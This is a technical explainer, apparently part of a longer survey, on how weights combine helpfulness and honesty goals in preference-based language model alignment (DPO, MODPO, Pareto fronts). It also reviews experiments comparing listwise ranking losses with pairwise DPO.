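When responses rank differently on helpfulness than on honesty, most methods use a weight vector to set how much each goal counts. The same weights can lead to different policies depending on whether a developer applies them to the rewards, to the distributions that each goal would produce alone, or to the training losses.

### Three places to put the weights

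Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$. Response A is the most helpful, C is the most honest and B is a compromise. The two goals have equal weights.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Honesty reward | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Optimal policy for helpfulness alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Optimal policy for honesty alone | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
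| Policy from mixed rewards | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Policy from mixed distributions | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Policy from mixed pairwise losses | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Mixing the rewards gives averages of 1, 1.25 and 1, so the optimal policy puts B first. Mixing the distributions, which means averaging the two single-goal policies, puts B last because B doesn't have the highest reward under either goal. Mixing the pairwise losses with equal weights leaves the policy at the reference, because the two goals rank all three pairs in opposite orders and their labels cancel.

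The first two policies differ more as $\beta$ shrinks. With $\beta = 0.1$, mixed rewards give B a probability of 86%, while mixed distributions give it 0.3% and split the rest almost evenly between A and C. Both policies have an average helpfulness of 1.00, but average honesty is 1.43 with mixed rewards and 1.00 with mixed distributions. Mixing distributions makes sense if the weights are the shares of users who want each style, but mixed rewards are better for a single user who wants some of both.

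It is easy to mix distributions by accident. The softmax cross-entropy loss from the previous section is linear in its target, so training on a weighted sum of two goals' losses is the same as training on the weighted average of their target distributions.

### The optimal policy as a geometric mean

The optimal policy for mixed rewards has a simple relationship to the single-goal policies. For a weight vector $w$, the solution to the KL-penalised objective is

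$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi_i$ for goal $i$ alone is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$, so $e^{r_i/\beta}$ is proportional to $\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting this for each goal gives

$$\pi_w \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{w_i} = \prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}.$$

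The reference policy cancels in the last step because the weights sum to one. The result is a weighted geometric mean of the single-goal policies, rescaled to sum to one. In the example, the geometric means are 0.227 for A, 0.292 for B and 0.227 for C, and rescaling them gives the mixed-reward row of the table. A geometric mean is small whenever one of its factors is tiny, so a response needs a non-negligible probability under every single-goal policy that has a substantial weight.

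Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, generalise the formula to cover measures of drift besides the KL divergence. They use it to combine separately trained models while generating text, without further training. They also show that averaging the models' parameters, which differs from averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, cannot always produce the optimal policy.

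The formula requires each $\pi_i$ to be the exact optimum for its own reward, and all of them to share a reference policy and a value of $\beta$. If the values of $\beta$ differ, the product contains $\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta_i$, and the weights no longer give the trade-off the user intended. For example, if a developer trains the helpfulness model with $\beta = 0.1$ and the honesty model with $\beta = 0.5$, equal weights act like weights of 0.83 on helpfulness and 0.17 on honesty. If the reference policies differ, the result stays close to a geometric mean of the references instead of to a single starting model.

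The formula also applies to whole responses. Rescaling it exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so Shi and colleagues apply the geometric mean one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is an approximation, because a choice that looks best for the next token can lead to a worse response overall.

### Weighted pairwise losses count votes

Another approach is to take a weighted sum of the DPO losses for each goal. Zhou and colleagues include this as a baseline called DPO loss weighting. They pool the preference pairs for two goals and multiply the loss on each pair by its goal's weight.

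Consider one pair on which the goals disagree. The goal that prefers the first response has a weight of 0.7 and the other has a weight of 0.3. If $d$ is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's, the combined loss is

$$-0.7 \log \sigma(d) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-d).$$

The derivative of the loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.7$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which means $d = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. This value depends on which response each goal prefers and on the goal's weight, but not on the rewards.

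Suppose the first goal prefers the first response by 0.1 points and the second goal prefers the second response by 5 points. Mixing the rewards gives a gap of $0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.3 \times 5 = -1.43$, which clearly favours the second response. The weighted loss is still lowest at a gap of 0.85 in favour of the first. When the goals agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as in training on a fixed order.

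The votes can also imply gaps that are inconsistent with each other. If the two goals rank three responses in opposite orders, the loss on each of the three pairs is lowest at a gap of 0.85 in the heavier goal's favour. The three gaps cannot all be 0.85, because the gap between the first and last responses must equal the sum of the two gaps between neighbouring responses. The total loss is lowest when the neighbouring gaps are each 0.58 and the gap between the first and last responses is 1.15.

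Noisy labels restore some information about how strong a preference is. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose A over B 73% of the time when judging helpfulness and 18% of the time when judging honesty. With equal weights the average is 46%, and the best gap is −0.17, compared with −0.25 for mixed rewards. A strong preference now counts for more than a weak one, but a goal can never contribute more than its full weight.

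### A DPO loss for mixed rewards

Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, applies the weights to the rewards and still trains on preference pairs. It needs pairs for one goal, $k$, and a reward model for each of the others. The derivation begins like that of DPO, by writing the mixed reward in terms of its optimal policy:

$$\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

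The pairs contain information only about $r_k$, so the next step is to isolate it:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i r_i(x,y)\right].$$

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula for goal $k$ cancels the term with $Z(x)$, as in DPO. Replacing $\pi_w$ with the policy in training gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\big(r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right).$$

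The margin is the sum divided by $w_k$. It measures how much the other goals favour the preferred response. If goal $k$ has all the weight, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

In the three-response example, suppose the pairs are labelled for helpfulness, a reward model scores honesty, and the two goals have equal weights. When A beats B, the honesty part of the sum is $0.5 \times (0 - 1.5) = -0.75$. The implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so the value inside $\sigma$ is $2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$, and the predicted probability that raters choose A for helpfulness is 82%. They actually choose it 73% of the time, so training lowers A's implicit reward relative to B's until the gap is −0.25, which equals the gap between their mixed rewards. The policy therefore correctly ranks B above A, even though the raters prefer A for helpfulness.

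This works because the raters sometimes choose B. If the dataset contained this pair only once, with A as the winner, the loss would still push A up, but less strongly than without the margin. The method relies on the model to average over many similar pairs, as DPO does.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the margin does not restrict which rewards the loss can represent. For any fixed function $g(x,y)$, every reward function has an equivalent of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - g$ for some policy $\pi$, because the reward plus $g$ is also a reward with an optimal policy. So if the rewards for the other goals are accurate, MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the mixed reward.

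The division by $w_k$ rules out a weight of zero on the goal that supplies the pairs. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by using a DPO-trained harmlessness model as the reward model, since that model is already the optimum when harmlessness has all the weight. If none of the goals has preference pairs, they label pairs at random. Random labels add a goal that favours no response, so only the margin determines which responses the model learns to prefer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may not describe how people combine their goals.

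### Do linear weights miss part of the Pareto front?

A common objection to weighted sums is that no choice of weights can reach some good trade-offs. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* argues that fixed linear weights provably fail on the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, where it bends inwards. Hayes and colleagues likewise distinguish the Pareto front from the convex hull, which they define as the policies that maximise some weighted sum.

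The objection is correct if the policy must always give the same response. If we replace B with a weaker compromise, D, which has a helpfulness reward of 1 and an honesty reward of 0.8, neither A nor C dominates D, but no weights give D the highest score. With equal weights, A and C both score 1 and D scores 0.9. With any other weights, the gap between D and the best response is larger.

But a language model can vary its responses. If it writes A half the time and C half the time, its average reward is 1 for both helpfulness and honesty. That matches D on helpfulness and beats it on honesty, so a policy that always writes D is no longer on the front.

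The same argument works in general because an average reward is linear in the response probabilities. A policy that follows one policy with probability $t$ and another the rest of the time has average rewards on the line segment between theirs. The set of attainable averages is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses the same linearity to write the average of a weighted reward as the weighted sum of the average rewards.

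Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that in a finite decision problem the attainable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. They also prove that maximising weighted sums with strictly positive weights finds all the Pareto-optimal stochastic policies and no others. If a goal's weight is zero, the maximiser may be a policy that another policy beats on that goal and matches on the rest. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) obtains a similar result for problems that run indefinitely. The corners then come from deterministic policies, and with $K$ goals, some mixture of at most $K$ of these policies is optimal for any scoring rule that rewards improvement on every goal.

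Even when the weights can reach every point on the front, they may not control which point the policy reaches. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The front is the straight line between them. With equal weights, every mixture of the two actions scores 0.5, so the weights do not determine which one to use. With any other weights, one end of the line scores highest, so moving the weight on the first goal from 0.49 to 0.51 shifts the policy from one end to the other.

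Corners cause the opposite problem. Without a KL penalty, the best policy stays at one corner over a range of weights, just as B stayed first among the cover letters.

Qiu and colleagues recommend a different rule, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\max_i \; w_i\,(V_i^* - V_i).$$

Here $V_i$ is the policy's average reward on goal $i$, and $V_i^*$ is the best achievable average. The paper's version also adds a tiny constant to each shortfall. In the two-action example, equal weights give the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give (0.65, 0.35), so each point on the line has its own weights.

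The KL penalty also removes the ambiguity. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that with the penalty, each weight vector has exactly one optimal policy, and varying the weights covers the whole front. With two goals, raising a goal's weight never worsens its score. The front and the scores here are measured in reward minus penalty, not reward alone.

Even so, equal steps in the weights do not produce equal steps in behaviour. For two goals and a single prompt, Jiang and colleagues derive the speed at which the policy moves along the front as the first goal's weight $w$ changes. In terms of a variance, their formula is

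$$v(w) = \frac{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}{\beta}\;\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[r_1(y) - r_2(y)\big].$$

Changing the weights has a large effect on the policy while it still produces responses that trade the goals off in different ways, and a small effect once it produces mostly one kind. In the two-action example with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, raising the first goal's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability of the better action for that goal from 50% to 77%. Raising the weight from 0.75 to 1 adds less than five percentage points.

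Jiang and colleagues' method, SURF, corrects for this by measuring the distances between the models trained so far and choosing new weights that should space them evenly. They tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that summarised Reddit posts, with summary quality and faithfulness as the goals. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring models on the front was about 5.9 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 2.9, although the estimate varied widely between batches of 64 prompts.

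### Where the objection holds

The convexity argument assumes that a system can use any stochastic policy, which may not be true in practice. For example, a language model that always picks the most probable next token is deterministic. Qiu and colleagues show that when policies are deterministic, linear weights can miss Pareto-optimal choices, as they miss D above.

A random policy can still be too limited to reach every mixture of rewards. For example, a model might write two words, choosing each independently from a "helpful" vocabulary with probability $p$ and from an "honest" one otherwise. The response gets a helpfulness reward of 1 only if both words are helpful, and an honesty reward of 1 only if both are honest. The average rewards are $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.5$ they are 0.25 each, whereas an equal mixture of the two extremes, $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, would get 0.5 each. The front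 therefore bends inwards, and every weighted sum is highest at one of the extremes. A model that conditions its second word on its first can avoid this by choosing both from the same vocabulary. Language models condition on their earlier words, but a network of fixed size that shares its parameters across millions of prompts can still fail to reach the full convex set.

Averages can also be the wrong thing to measure. A user who receives one cover letter may prefer the mild compromise D to an even chance of A or C, even though the even chance has better average rewards. If the user cares about the worse of the two rewards on each response, D scores 0.8 while A and C score 0. A weighted sum of averages cannot represent that preference, but training on the smaller of the two rewards can, because it combines the rewards for each response before averaging.

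Optimisation is a separate difficulty. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* bases much of its case on the non-convex relationship between a model's parameters and its average rewards. This relationship can trap training at a poor solution, but it does not by itself make the attainable set non-convex. The paper adjusts the training signal during training. One version multiplies the reward by a larger factor when a new checkpoint increases the hypervolume. On maths problems with the REINFORCE algorithm and weights that favoured accuracy, this raised average accuracy from 0.789 to 0.805, with slightly shorter and clearer answers. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.798 to 0.788. These results show how well training went, but they do not test whether some fixed weights could have reached the same points.

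*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses conflicts between gradients, the directions in parameter space that change each goal's loss fastest. A step based on the weighted average of the gradients can reduce one DPO loss while increasing another, even if some other step would reduce both. The method searches near the weighted average for a direction that makes more progress on the goal that is improving least. It then limits the correction so that no goal's share of it exceeds the weight the user chose for that goal.

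The theorem guarantees convergence to Pareto-critical points, where no small step improves every loss at once. This is weaker than Pareto optimality, because a larger step might still improve every loss. Any point where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero is Pareto-critical, so ordinary training on the weighted loss has the same kind of guarantee. The method may find better solutions in practice, but the theorem does not establish that. Because the method uses weighted DPO losses, its target optimum still depends on vote counts.

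### What comparisons reveal about the goals

So far the rewards for each goal have been known. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, by Drago, Mussi and colleagues, studies whether a learner can recover these rewards from overall comparisons, without separate feedback on each goal. A rater sees two options and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect.

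Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model to these four answers. The scores for the two preference answers depend on the sum of the reward gaps over all the goals, while the score for "incomparable" grows with how much the gaps differ from one another. Between A and B, for example, the gaps are 1 for helpfulness and −1.5 for honesty. Their sum is only −0.5, but they differ by 2.5, which makes "incomparable" more likely.

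Letting raters answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss, so training may stop at a local minimum. If the learner finds the global minimum, the error in its predicted answers shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. At a local minimum, their bound on the error has an extra term proportional to how often raters answer "incomparable", and more data does not remove it. These bounds assume that raters follow the model and that the rewards are linear in known features.

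Predicting the answers perfectly would still not reveal every goal. The comparisons determine the sum of the rewards. With two goals, they don't determine which goal is which or how strongly the goals conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards produce the same answers.

This affects what the weights do. If the learner uses a value for the raters' sensitivity to conflict that is twice the true one, it underestimates the conflict by half, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the learned goals act like weights of 0.65 and 0.35 on the real ones. If the learner has also swapped the goals, they act like 0.35 and 0.65, so a user who increases the weight on "helpfulness" gets more honesty.

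Equal weights on the learned rewards always give the right policy. With two goals, strictly positive weights give policies that are Pareto-optimal for the true rewards, but these policies may not reach the ends of the Pareto front. With three goals, the policies are Pareto-optimal if the weights are close enough to equal. At the most extreme weights, a policy may be suboptimal, but no other policy can beat it on all three goals by more than a quarter of the largest range of any goal. With more than three goals, the theorem covers only weights near equal. Datasets that label each goal separately avoid the confusion about which goal is which.

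### Equal weights and unequal influence

Equal weights may not give the goals equal influence, even when the rewards are separate and accurate, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. If the helpfulness rewards in the example were 10, 5 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, equal weights would give mixed rewards of 5, 3.25 and 1, and the policy would write A 84% of the time instead of 30%. Multiplying the helpfulness rewards by five has the same effect as changing the weights to 0.83 and 0.17 and dividing $\beta$ by three.

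Adding a constant to a reward still changes nothing, so only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. If every response scores 9 out of 10 on a goal, that goal has no influence, whatever its weight.

The scale of a reward learned from comparisons measures how much raters agree, not how important the goal is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair on which 95% of raters agree has a reward gap of 2.94, and a pair on which 60% agree has a gap of 0.41. If 95% of raters typically agree about politeness and 60% about honesty, equal weights can give politeness about seven times as much influence as honesty.

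Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, describe how the goals affect one another during training. For a small KL-penalised step of size $\eta$, the average reward on goal $m$ changes by approximately

$$\eta \sum_j w_j \,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j),$$

where the covariance is over the policy's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. A goal improves if responses with a high mixed reward also tend to score well on that goal, and gets worse if they tend to score badly.

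At the start of the example, the variance of helpfulness is 0.67, the variance of honesty is 0.72 and their covariance is −0.67. With equal weights, the formula predicts no initial change in helpfulness and a slight rise in honesty. Multiplying the helpfulness rewards by five makes the covariance between honesty and the mixed reward −1.31, so honesty falls even though its weight is still one half. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation would remove the difference in scale but not the covariances between goals, and the standard deviations change as the policy learns.

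When two goals favour the same response, moving weight to one of them can even lower the average reward for that goal. Suppose the first of two responses is better by 1 point on helpfulness and 2 points on honesty, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy. With all the weight on honesty, the policy produces the better response 88% of the time. Moving all the weight to helpfulness reduces this to 73%, because the smaller reward gap does less to overcome the KL penalty. Average helpfulness therefore falls. This is consistent with the result Jiang and colleagues prove, because the penalty falls by more than the helpfulness reward does.

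Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on maths problems. One method failed to learn on both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With the other eight, answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base became shorter and clearer but less accurate. Under the same training procedure, only the fixed weighted sum had this problem on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Lu and Jiang propose raising a goal's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. On a Qwen2.5 model, this increased final accuracy from 0.358 with fixed weights to 0.435, although accuracy still ended 0.101 below its peak.

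## Experiments: ranking losses against pairwise DPO

Researchers can test ranking losses without weights by training on lists ordered by overall quality. These experiments vary both how many responses the model sees for each prompt and how the loss uses them. All-pairs DPO helps to separate the two effects. The difference between DPO on one pair and DPO on all pairs measures the value of the extra responses, while the difference between all-pairs DPO and a listwise loss measures the value of the listwise form. Plackett-Luce theory predicts that this second difference will be small.

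### LiPO and the T5 experiments

Liu and colleagues ran an early, broad comparison of losses on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering requests from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Their policy was T5-large, which has 770 million parameters and is small by current standards. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a fine-tuned version of it. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. They then trained a policy with each loss on the same labelled lists.

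A larger Google model, PaLM 2, compared the trained model's responses with the reference responses in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which it chose the trained model's response.

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 58.6 | 28.9 |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| All-pairs DPO | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

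The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 point. LiPO-λ is clearly ahead of all-pairs DPO on the dialogues, but their intervals overlap on the summaries. Plackett-Luce is no better than all-pairs DPO on either task. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ's lead on the dialogues shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0 (69.8% against 68.8%).

Softmax cross-entropy did badly, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it suits lists with only a few relevant items, such as clicks on search results. The way they built the targets may also have contributed. With eight responses, the average win probabilities always add up to four, so even a response certain to beat the other seven gets a target of only 23%. The experiment did not test Chen and colleagues' version of this loss, which has a temperature that can sharpen the targets.

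Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. When shown one summary from each of three models, they chose LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, all-pairs DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%, with no clear winner in the rest. Their average quality ratings on a five-point scale were much closer, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 respectively. For dialogues, they chose LiPO-λ 27% of the time and each of the others 20%.

The reward model had produced the training labels in all of these experiments, so Liu and colleagues also tested the losses on OpenAssistant, a dataset of responses ranked by people. They trained on 2,600 prompts with three responses each. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference response, all-pairs DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. The order is the same as for the dialogues, but there were only 155 test prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is two or three prompts. The labels also came from ranks alone,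 so every list had the same three values. LiPO-λ could emphasise the top of the list, but it could not use differences in how much better one response was than the next.

### Extra responses or a better loss?

Zhao and colleagues included DPO on a single pair, so the two effects can be compared. They combined four responses per prompt from UltraFeedback with five from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, and scored all nine with the reward model ArmoRM. Each training list contained the two best responses, the two worst and four of the others. Single-pair DPO used only the best and the worst.

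The table shows their results for Mistral-7B, as percentage win rates against the same model before preference training. The first two columns use reward models as judges and the next two use GPT-4 Turbo.

| Loss | Pairwise judge | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, single pair | 71.9 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 52.2 | 67.4 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 84.4 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 63.4 | 79.2 |
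| DPO, all pairs | 85.3 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 61.6 | 78.3 |
| Plackett-Luce (ListMLE) | 83.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 66.6 | 79.4 |
| LambdaRank, the loss in LiPO-λ | 85.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 69.1 | 80.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues' NDCG loss | 85.0 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 67.8 | 80.9 |

The averages are the same in the version published a year later, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025).

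Going from one pair to all pairs adds 10.9 points, and replacing all-pairs DPO with the best listwise loss adds another 2.6. About four fifths of the total gain therefore comes from using more responses. The number of comparisons matters less, since comparing the best response with each of the other seven uses a quarter of the pairs and has a slightly higher average than all-pairs DPO.

Even the NDCG loss's 2.6-point lead over all-pairs DPO is uncertain. It comes entirely from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, since both reward models score all-pairs DPO slightly higher. MT-Bench accounts for 60% of the lead but has only 80 questions.

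The published version also has results for RankNet, a pairwise loss from search research. RankNet averages 85.6 over the three measures reported for it (all but MT-Bench), and the NDCG loss averages 85.2. As Liu and colleagues describe it, RankNet is the logistic loss on pairs, the same formula as all-pairs DPO. Yet RankNet scored 86.9 on AlpacaEval, while all-pairs DPO scored 82.8. Zhao and colleagues do not list RankNet in their table of training objectives, so their implementation may differ. If it does not, chance in training can produce a gap of 4.1 points, nearly as large as the NDCG loss's lead over all-pairs DPO on AlpacaEval.

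The choice of $\beta$ matters more than the choice between these losses. Over the same three measures, all-pairs DPO averages 78.4 with $\beta = 0.1$, 83.8 with 0.05 and 76.4 with 0.01. Single-pair DPO did best at 0.01, the lowest value Zhao and colleagues tried for Mistral-7B, so an even lower value might have narrowed the gap between training on one pair and training on eight responses.

Results from other models are less lopsided. On Qwen2-0.5B, single-pair DPO averaged 57.1, all-pairs DPO 58.7 and the NDCG loss 60.2, so the extra responses and the change of loss contributed about equally. Plackett-Luce scored 58.2, slightly below all-pairs DPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the NDCG loss beat all-pairs DPO by 1.2 to 1.7 points on three measures but trailed it by 1.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

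Zhao and colleagues also asked 20 people to compare pairs of responses, with 300 comparisons in total across three match-ups. The raters preferred the NDCG model to the DPO model 55% of the time and to the LiPO model 54% of the time. If each match-up had 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around 55% runs from about 45% to 65%, which includes an even split.

It is also unclear why the NDCG loss works. Trained models tended to get worse when the smooth loss approximated true NDCG more closely. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strict ranking can push down good responses with nearly equal labels, and that a close approximation brings back the flat regions of true NDCG.

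### Good and bad sets instead of rankings

*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) splits the responses to each prompt into an accepted set and a rejected set, according to whether they score above or below the average. Its loss, MPO, exponentiates the implicit rewards and increases the accepted set's share of the total. It does not use the order of responses within each set. A weighted version gives more influence to responses that score far from the average.

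In the experiments, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were trained on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

| Loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| NC2-DPO | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| Softmax cross-entropy with a temperature | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| MPO with one accepted response | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 |
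| Weighted MPO | 20.3 | 20.1 |

The name NC2-DPO suggests DPO on all "n choose 2" pairs. If so, using every pair made the results worse on both models, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues describe standard DPO as training on the best and worst responses. Including the two middle responses adds pairs whose responses are closer in quality and whose labels are probably less reliable. This could explain the drop, but the experiment does not test it.

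More responses alone are therefore not enough, and the form of the loss made a larger difference here. But the improvement did not extend to every benchmark. On MT-Bench, weighted MPO scored 7.3 and DPO 6.7 for Mistral-7B, but only 7.8 and 7.7 separated them for Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard, weighted MPO scored 12.8 and DPO 12.7 for Mistral-7B, and both scored 18.5 for Llama-3-8B.

Gupta and colleagues report a much larger gain when an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B generates its own training responses. MPO reaches 49.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO. But they took the DPO figure from another paper, so differences in the training set-up could explain some or all of the gap.

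### The experiments of 2026

Wu and colleagues compared DPO with Plackett-Luce on Qwen3 models, again using the four responses per prompt in UltraFeedback. They measured how well each model ranked unseen responses using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With clean training labels, DPO scored slightly higher on the 0.6-billion-parameter model (0.298 against 0.288), and Plackett-Luce scored higher on the 8-billion-parameter model (0.362 against 0.316). On the larger model, Plackett-Luce ordered about 68% of pairs correctly and DPO about 66%. The DPO baseline learned from chosen and rejected responses, and there was no separate all-pairs baseline, so Plackett-Luce's advantage on the larger model may come from the extra responses.

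The two losses differed more when the researchers moved a worse response to the top of every training list. On the smaller model, τ fell to 0.04 for DPO and 0.12 for Plackett-Luce. DPO has no correct preference to learn from when a pair has the wrong winner, but a list of four still has the other three responses in the right order. Adding the robust term with $\rho = 0.05$ raised τ to 0.15, but with $\rho = 0.10$ it was back at 0.12. The 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

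In a second experiment, the policy generated new responses during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, with the best setting of the robust term for each model.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses | 7.8 | 25.0 |
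| Four responses | 5.9 | 23.8 |
| Two responses, robust loss | 10.2 | 27.7 |
| Four responses, robust loss | 10.5 | 28.9 |

Without the robust term, increasing the number of responses from two to four did not help. Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness makes longer lists more reliable, which fits these numbers. However, the robust term also improved training on two responses. When both versions used it, the two extra responses added only 0.3 and 1.2 points.

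Haldar and colleagues directly compared Plackett-Luce with pairwise DPO using five training seeds, so their standard errors reflect random variation in training. Five models of different ability answered each prompt, and a reward model ranked the answers. The researchers kept only lists with clear gaps between neighbouring scores. They then measured the Spearman correlation between the trained model's ranking and the reward model's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

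On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation rose from 0.031 before training to 0.100 with DPO and 0.113 with Plackett-Luce. On two other models, Plackett-Luce's lead was only 0.005, which on one of them was about the size of the standard errors. Both methods ran for the same number of optimisation steps. A ranking of five responses contains ten pairs, so if each step processes the same number of training examples, DPO sees only a tenth as many rankings. Plackett-Luce's lead may therefore reflect the amount of data it saw.

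Their own method, f-RPO, had a much larger effect. Its reverse-KL version, which measures divergence differently than the total-variation version does, reached a correlation of 0.165 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The next table compares the ranking losses, including the Mallows loss from Tang and Feng's RCPO framework, by their AlpacaEval win rates against the model before training.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
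|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |
| Mallows (RCPO) | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |

All these losses were applied to ranked lists of five responses, but their win rates differ by up to 26 points, so the choice of loss can matter a great deal. The comparison doesn't show that f-RPO's advantage comes from using lists, because it includes no version of f-RPO trained on single pairs. The starting models had no instruction tuning, and f-RPO scores each response separately instead of only the differences between responses. Directly raising the probability of good responses may have taught these models to answer requests at all. A loss on pairs could also do this.

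The newer experiments support only part of the pattern in Zhao and colleagues' Mistral results. Plackett-Luce still performs similarly to DPO when the labels are clean, as the theory predicts. Other losses sometimes do much better, but extra responses do not always help.

### How long should the list be?

Liu and colleagues varied the list length on Reddit summaries. Most losses improved with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. Zhao and colleagues give exact figures for Qwen2-0.5B. The table shows win rates judged by the pairwise judge, with $\beta = 0.1$.

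| Loss | 2 responses | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs DPO | 60.8 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | 60.1 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 63.0 |
| LambdaRank | 60.9 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 62.3 |
| NDCG loss | 61.9 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 64.3 |

All-pairs DPO and Plackett-Luce make nearly all their improvement between two and four responses. LambdaRank, the loss behind LiPO-λ, improves steadily but stays below all-pairs DPO from four responses onwards, so the advantage that Liu and colleagues found for it does not appear here.

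The first column also gives a rough idea of the noise. With two responses, Plackett-Luce and all-pairs DPO are the same loss, yet their results differ by 0.6 points. That difference is larger than the NDCG loss's 0.4-point lead over all-pairs DPO with eight responses.

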